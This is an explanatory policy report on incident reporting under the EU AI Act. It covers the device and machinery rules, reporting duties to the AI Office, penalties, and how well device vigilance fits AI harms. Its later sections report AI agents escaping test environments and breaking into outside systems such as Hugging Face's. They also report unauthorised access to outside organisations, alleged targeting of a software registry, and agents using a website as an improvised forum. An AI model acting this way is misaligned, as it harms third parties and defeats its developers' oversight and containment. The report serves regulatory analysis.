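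Industry wanted medical devices in Section B, and Parliament proposed moving them there. Negotiations collapsed on 28 April 2026 over which products belonged in which section, according to the trade association techUK. The deal of 7 May kept medical devices in Section A and moved machinery out of it. The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the compromise reaffirmed that the AI Act applies across sectors.

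The amendment's recitals don't explain why machinery and medical devices were treated differently. They say the AI Act deals with risks that product laws don't fully address, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour, but this applies to industrial robots as much as to scanners. For machinery, they cite overlapping rules and the specific nature of the sector. MedTech Europe's *AI act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) welcomed the change for machinery, which it says will save a typical smaller manufacturer up to €600,000 in duplicate compliance costs in the first year. Both organisations are industry associations that wanted medical devices to get the same treatment.

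Moving devices to Section B would remove few reports, since Article 73 already leaves the reporting of injuries to the MDR. In the scan case, the report due on 12 March would still be required, but not the one due on 3 May. The device authority might still learn of the unequal miss rates through the MDR's rules on injuries and trends, but nobody would have to report them as a possible breach of rights. The Commission's December 2025 proposal on devices would still move them to Section B.

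The change for machinery came at short notice and was long contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an article from KAN, the German commission on workplace safety and standards. The machinery rules that are to reflect Article 73 will go into an annex on health and safety requirements for the design and construction of machines. A duty to notify an authority fits awkwardly there, especially if it concerns fundamental rights.

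The one concession to devices is that the Commission must specify, by 2 August 2027, where Section A product laws already provide equivalent protection, so that parts of Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 need not apply as well. This power doesn't cover Article 73, so the Commission can't use it to end reports of rights breaches, but it could narrow the duty under Article 20 to tell authorities about dangerous systems.

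### Reports that go to the AI Office

Under the new Article 75(1a), some providers of high-risk systems report to the AI Office, part of the Commission, instead of a national authority. This applies mainly when the same company or corporate group developed both the high-risk system and the general-purpose model it is built on. For example, OpenAI would report to the AI Office if it sold a hiring tool built on its own model, but a start-up that built a hiring tool on OpenAI's model would report to the national authority.

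The rule also covers AI systems that are, or form part of, the largest online platforms and search engines. For systems built on a company's own model, the European Parliament and Council left national authorities responsible for those in Annex I products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and for certain systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The scan-reading company would therefore never use this route.

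The deadlines stay the same. The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If a hiring tool from an Irish company discriminates against applicants in Poland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority, but Article 75(1a) doesn't require it to inform the Polish one.

Article 55(1)(c) also requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", whether or not anyone has built the model into a high-risk system. The Act sets no deadline in days for this duty and defines a serious incident only for AI systems, not for models. Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) supplies most of the missing detail. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board accept it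 as an adequate way to show compliance, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or their transfer by the model itself | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
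| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. A reasonably likely causal link is enough to trigger the duty to report. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, send a final report within 60 days of resolving it, and keep its records for at least five years. It may combine similar incidents in one report, which Article 73 doesn't provide for.

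Article 73 has no equivalent of the five-day category. The code also applies throughout a model's life, including before release, so it can cover incidents during testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the AI Office, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026).

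Under the code, a near miss alone doesn't trigger a report, but a company must include data on near misses if they form a pattern that it can reasonably connect to a serious incident.

The Commission published a reporting form for these models in November 2025. In the form, the Commission states that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts that this will hold in practice. The form also lacks a clear field for marking a report as initial, intermediate or final.

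### Which failures to report can lead to fines

Article 99(4) of the AI Act lists the duties whose breach can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the lower figure applies. Article 73 isn't on the list, and the 2026 amendment didn't add it.

A provider can still be fined under Article 99(4) indirectly. The list includes the provider duties in Article 16, which require a quality management system with procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider without those procedures could therefore face the full fine. It's less clear what happens to a provider that has good written procedures but doesn't send the report.

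Article 99(1) requires member states to set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties in national law for any infringement of the Act. These can include fines, warnings and non-monetary measures, so the penalty for failing to report a death may differ between countries.

The AI Office has a clearer power under Article 75c, which lets it impose the Article 99(4) fines on the providers it supervises for breaching any applicable provision, "including those not listed". If OpenAI failed to report an incident with its own hiring tool, it could face a fine of up to 3% of turnover, while the start-up that used OpenAI's model would face whatever penalty its national law provided. The Commission can also fine model providers up to the same maximum under Article 101 for breaching Article 55.

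Deployers are more exposed to fines than providers in one respect. Article 99(4) lists Article 26, which requires deployers to report incidents. A private hospital that doesn't report an incident therefore directly risks the €15 million or 3% fine, while a provider that receives the hospital's report and doesn't forward it to the authority may not.

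## Can a system built for device failures catch AI failures?

Device vigilance gave legislators a routine that many companies and regulators already knew. Companies send a first report quickly and preserve evidence, and authorities can order a recall. Other governments have also adapted existing systems. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that reporting duties for AI mostly run through channels built for other purposes.

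Voluntary collections of AI incidents are a weak substitute for a formal reporting system. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) notes that public databases such as the AI Incident Database often lack the details needed to learn from an incident, and that companies contribute little to them. Eight of the nine safety-critical US industries it studied, which include aviation, dams and pesticides, had reporting systems beyond independent databases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) says that even perfectly designed safety rules can't prevent every serious harm, and that existing regulators may have the powers to deal with problems that reports uncover.

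Device vigilance works best when someone notices the harm, investigators can trace it to one product, a single case is informative, and the product stays the same while they examine it. These conditions usually hold for a broken pacemaker but less often for an AI system.

### Harm that nobody notices

A patient whose infusion pump fails usually sees a doctor, but a job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) notes that providers and deployers may be unable to detect incidents with diffuse effects, which leaves detection to the people affected. Automated monitoring also misses many ordinary faults. In a study the paper cites of cloud services for generative AI, people rather than monitoring software reported 38.3% of incidents.

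Device incidents also go unreported. Kale, Dattani and colleagues (2024), in *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, give several reasons: people don't recognise that the device contributed, don't know how to report the incident, or work where reporting isn't the custom. By contrast, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. But a bird strike is easier to notice than a wrong score in a hiring system, because it often leaves a dent and a dead bird.

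The best reply is that AI systems can record every decision they make, so a provider that analyses its logs can find harm that no user has noticed. This is seldom possible with a wheelchair. Article 72 of the AI Act already requires providers to collect and analyse performance data. Article 85 also lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority, but the rejected applicant would first need some reason to suspect one.

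### Harm with several possible causes

Even a death can be hard to attribute to an AI system. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, point out that a death during a device's use may not have been caused by the device, and even if it was, the AI may not have been responsible. Outside medicine, the chain of possible causes can be longer. A bank might refuse a loan after combining one company's credit score with another's fraud check and a summary written by a third company's language model. Each provider could argue that its own product probably didn't cause the refusal. Sidhu and colleagues observe that no single company in such a chain can see all the warning signs.

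Some harm may come from several AI systems together. Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* gives the example of Pravda, a Russian network that spread pro-Kremlin stories. Several AI models then repeated these stories as legitimate information. The article argues that this damages public debate without causing any single identifiable harm. An incident form has no obvious place to record that kind of damage.

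The loan example would be easier to report under the AI Act than the objection suggests. The Act requires a reasonable likelihood of a causal link rather than proof, it covers indirect causes, and the provider has to investigate after reporting. If all three companies kept their records, investigators could also rerun the application, changing one component at a time, to find out which system made the difference.

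### Harm too small for any one customer to see

Suppose 200 employers use the same hiring tool, and each receives 500 applications a year from one ethnic group. The tool rejected 10% of these applicants before an update and rejects 12% after it.

| | One employer | All 200 employers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants from the group | 500 | 100,000 |
| Expected rejections at 10% | 50 | 10,000 |
| Rejections at 12% | 60 | 12,000 |
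| Standard deviation at 10% | 6.7 | 95 |
| Excess, in standard deviations | 1.5 | 21 |

The standard deviation measures how far the number of rejections typically strays from the expected number by chance. For one employer, it is the square root of 500 × 0.1 × 0.9. Chance alone would produce 60 or more rejections about one time in twelve, so an employer who noticed the rise would have little reason to blame the software. Pooling the figures from 200 employers would make the excess 200 times larger but the standard deviation only about 14 times larger, which would let the provider rule out chance.

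Roughly 2,000 people lost a chance at a job, but nobody can say which 2,000, because the other 10,000 would have been rejected anyway and every individual rejection looks normal. The AI Act left out the device rule on trend reporting, which applies to incidents and side-effects that somebody has already recognised. If legislators copied that rule into the AI Act, the provider in this example might still have nothing to count. The rule would have to cover outcomes, such as the rejection rate for each group, whether or not anyone had complained.

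Such a rule would have practical problems. Employers may not record applicants' ethnicity, or may not want to share the results with the AI provider. With 100,000 applicants, a rise from 10% to 10.2% is about two standard deviations, so the rule would need a minimum effect size as well as a significance test. The provider would also have to check whether the applicants had changed, because a significance test doesn't show why a rate rose.

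Article 73 could still cover the hiring case. If the provider pooled its data and concluded that the tool broke equality law, it would probably have to report a fundamental-rights incident. But only the pooled data would show interference on the large scale that the draft guidance requires. Article 73 does not require the provider to tell anyone about a suspicious rise before it reaches that conclusion.

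Schwab and colleagues cite a 2026 comparison of the EU and Californian rules by Gomez and colleagues, which found no mechanism for combining related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem. The hiring case, for example, could count as one incident, 200 or 2,000.

### Software that changes during the investigation

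A provider may update its AI system several times before an investigation ends, and the version that caused the harm may no longer be running anywhere, whereas a failed pacemaker stays unchanged in the laboratory. But a provider can keep an exact copy of each version, which is an advantage over hardware. Investigators with the right version, settings and input can repeat a decision many times without destroying evidence.

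A saved copy of an AI system doesn't preserve the conditions in which people used it. Babic and colleagues describe two ways an unchanged model can get worse. In *covariate shift*, the population changes, as when a scan-reading model trained mostly on middle-aged patients starts being used mostly on elderly ones. In *concept drift*, the relationship between the data and the predicted outcome changes, as when a new treatment makes an old warning sign less predictive of harm. Investigators therefore need to know who the system was used on, as well as how the software worked.

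Keeping those records can be difficult. Sidhu and colleagues warn that deployers may be unable to monitor everything users give a model, that the memory systems of AI agents may not support an investigation, and that logging user data raises privacy concerns.

### How vigilance has worked for AI devices

The best evidence comes from the United States, where manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports in the FDA's public database from 2010 to 2023. Of the reports, 857 described malfunctions, 84 injuries and two deaths. Both deaths involved users of the same blood glucose monitor, and neither report contained any indication that the device was to blame.

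That glucose monitor and a system for identifying microbes accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. They weren't necessarily the worst products, because the database doesn't record how often people used each device, and the two manufacturers may have reported problems more diligently than others.

Many reports lacked basic facts:

| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
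| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

Two of the paper's figures don't match its own counts. It gives 73% for the second row, but the 610 reports it lists as lacking that information are 65% of the total. It also attributes more than 98% of reports to fewer than five devices, but its table shows that the four most frequently reported product categories account for only 82%. On either set of numbers, the reports are heavily concentrated in a few products and many are incomplete, but the comparison with other devices is less reliable than it looks.

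Babic and colleagues' most important objection is that bias against a group, poor performance on rare diseases and drift don't fit the usual categories of malfunction on the FDA's reporting form. A manufacturer can easily report a wrong glucose reading, but it has no natural way to report that a model has become slightly less accurate for one group of patients.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covered 691 devices cleared up to July 2023 and found 489 incident reports, which concerned only 36 devices (5.2%). The other 655 may have been safe, rarely used or poorly monitored, and the data don't show which. Slightly more devices, 5.8%, were recalled, which suggests that incident reports aren't the only way manufacturers and the FDA find problems. The study found no reported bias assessment for 91.3% of the devices. Without one, a regulator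 has no public baseline for judging a change like the one in the hiring example.

Lyell and colleagues (2023) examined US reports from 2015 to 2021. According to Babic and colleagues' summary, the study found that user errors and how people used the devices in practice were particularly likely to cause harm. The Commission's draft guidance excludes unexpected user errors, so it may miss some of these harms.

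Researchers can't yet do a comparable European study with Eudamed, because using its vigilance module isn't compulsory. The US figures are also only a rough guide to reporting under Article 73, since they come from reports made under a different law, about products that doctors and patients watch fairly closely.

### The dispute over near misses

In the United States, a manufacturer must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. That explains why malfunctions make up 91% of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues found. If the FDA had required reports only when harm occurred, as Article 73 does, it might have received only 86 of them.

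An invented example illustrates both sides of the argument. A system ranks a million emergency patients a year and makes a dangerous mistake with one in 1,000 of them. Staff catch 99% of the mistakes, leaving 990 near misses and 10 injuries a year. On average, a near miss occurs every nine hours and an injury every five weeks. If near misses had to be reported, the authority could learn of the problem over a month earlier, but it would also receive 99 near-miss reports for every injury report.

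Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. They also warn that large numbers of automated alerts already take considerable work to check. Public authorities may have few people to spare for this. The Commission unit that evaluates general-purpose models had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Most Article 73 reports will go to national authorities instead, but they too will have to read every report or risk missing something.

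More reports don't guarantee more knowledge. Babic and colleagues couldn't tell from many reports of misidentified microbes whether the mistake had put anyone in danger.

The overload argument is strongest against reporting every near miss separately. The 990 mistakes in the example are similar, so a periodic summary, which device law allows for serious incidents, could cover them in a few pages. California's law on frontier models takes a narrower approach. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, it requires developers to report certain events before any harm occurs, including cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially increases catastrophic risk. The law excludes cases provoked by a test designed to produce that behaviour. A short list of dangerous near misses is easier to handle than a general duty to report, though it will leave out dangers that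 legislators didn't think of.

### Other ways to design a reporting system

Wei and Heim argue that a reporting system can be designed for learning from mistakes or for holding companies responsible for them, but that few do both well. An engineer has little reason to volunteer an embarrassing error to an agency that can fine their employer. Article 73 serves accountability more than learning, since reports go to authorities that can restrict or recall the product.

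They point to aviation as a model for learning from incidents. The US regulator runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, including pilots, flight attendants, air traffic controllers and technicians. Reports can be anonymous or confidential. If a report is confidential, the body receiving it knows who sent it but limits who else can find out. For AI, a confidential channel could collect near misses that Article 73 doesn't cover. In the hiring case, a data analyst at the provider who had seen the pooled figures could use the channel even if the company's lawyers thought there was no breach to report. But a voluntary system depends on people coming forward, and companies could leave out their most damaging cases.

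Wei and Heim therefore suggest that governments may need separate systems for separate goals, such as a confidential one for industry and another in which citizens' reports can lead to an audit. As an example of widely dispersed harm, they cite pesticides, where farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, laboratories and several government agencies all contribute information. Using more channels collects more of the evidence, but someone then has to match reports of the same event.

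The hiring case seems to need something closer to the monitoring of medicines. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* uses a term that Embi proposed in 2021 for applying drug-safety methods to algorithms in healthcare. Researchers would study how a system performs across a large and representative population after approval, instead of relying on someone to recognise each error. In hiring, this could detect the rise from 10% to 12%. However, it requires outcome data from many customers and is slower than a phone call about a system that has just injured someone, so it would work better alongside incident reports than in their place.

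### The Hugging Face incident

The first major test of the EU's AI incident rules was the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. It concerned Article 55, the duty for general-purpose models, rather than Article 73, because no high-risk AI system was involved. The case is still useful here because the basic idea of both duties is that a company learns of serious harm, links it to its product and tells an authority.

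Somebody noticed this harm, but finding out who was responsible took longer. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a statement attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent five days before OpenAI announced that its models were behind it. Bastians and Herbosch argue that the AI Act required OpenAI's report to the AI Office in this case but may not require one in future cases.

The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree about what happens when a model escapes a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may apply even to models that a company never releases.

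The severity threshold creates another gap. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had sent no formal report about two other incidents. In one, independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws. In the other, its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. If so, the AI Office will depend on outsiders to learn about all but the most severe failures.

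Incidents in testing may also be common. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten evaluation runs where agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. Under the code of practice, a near miss alone doesn't trigger a report, so if Hugging Face had blocked the intrusion in time, OpenAI might not have had to report it.

The Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August and used them that month to ask leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

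In October the AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Ideally, a reporting system would already have given the Commission the number of incidents.

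By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, despite the research exemption. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.
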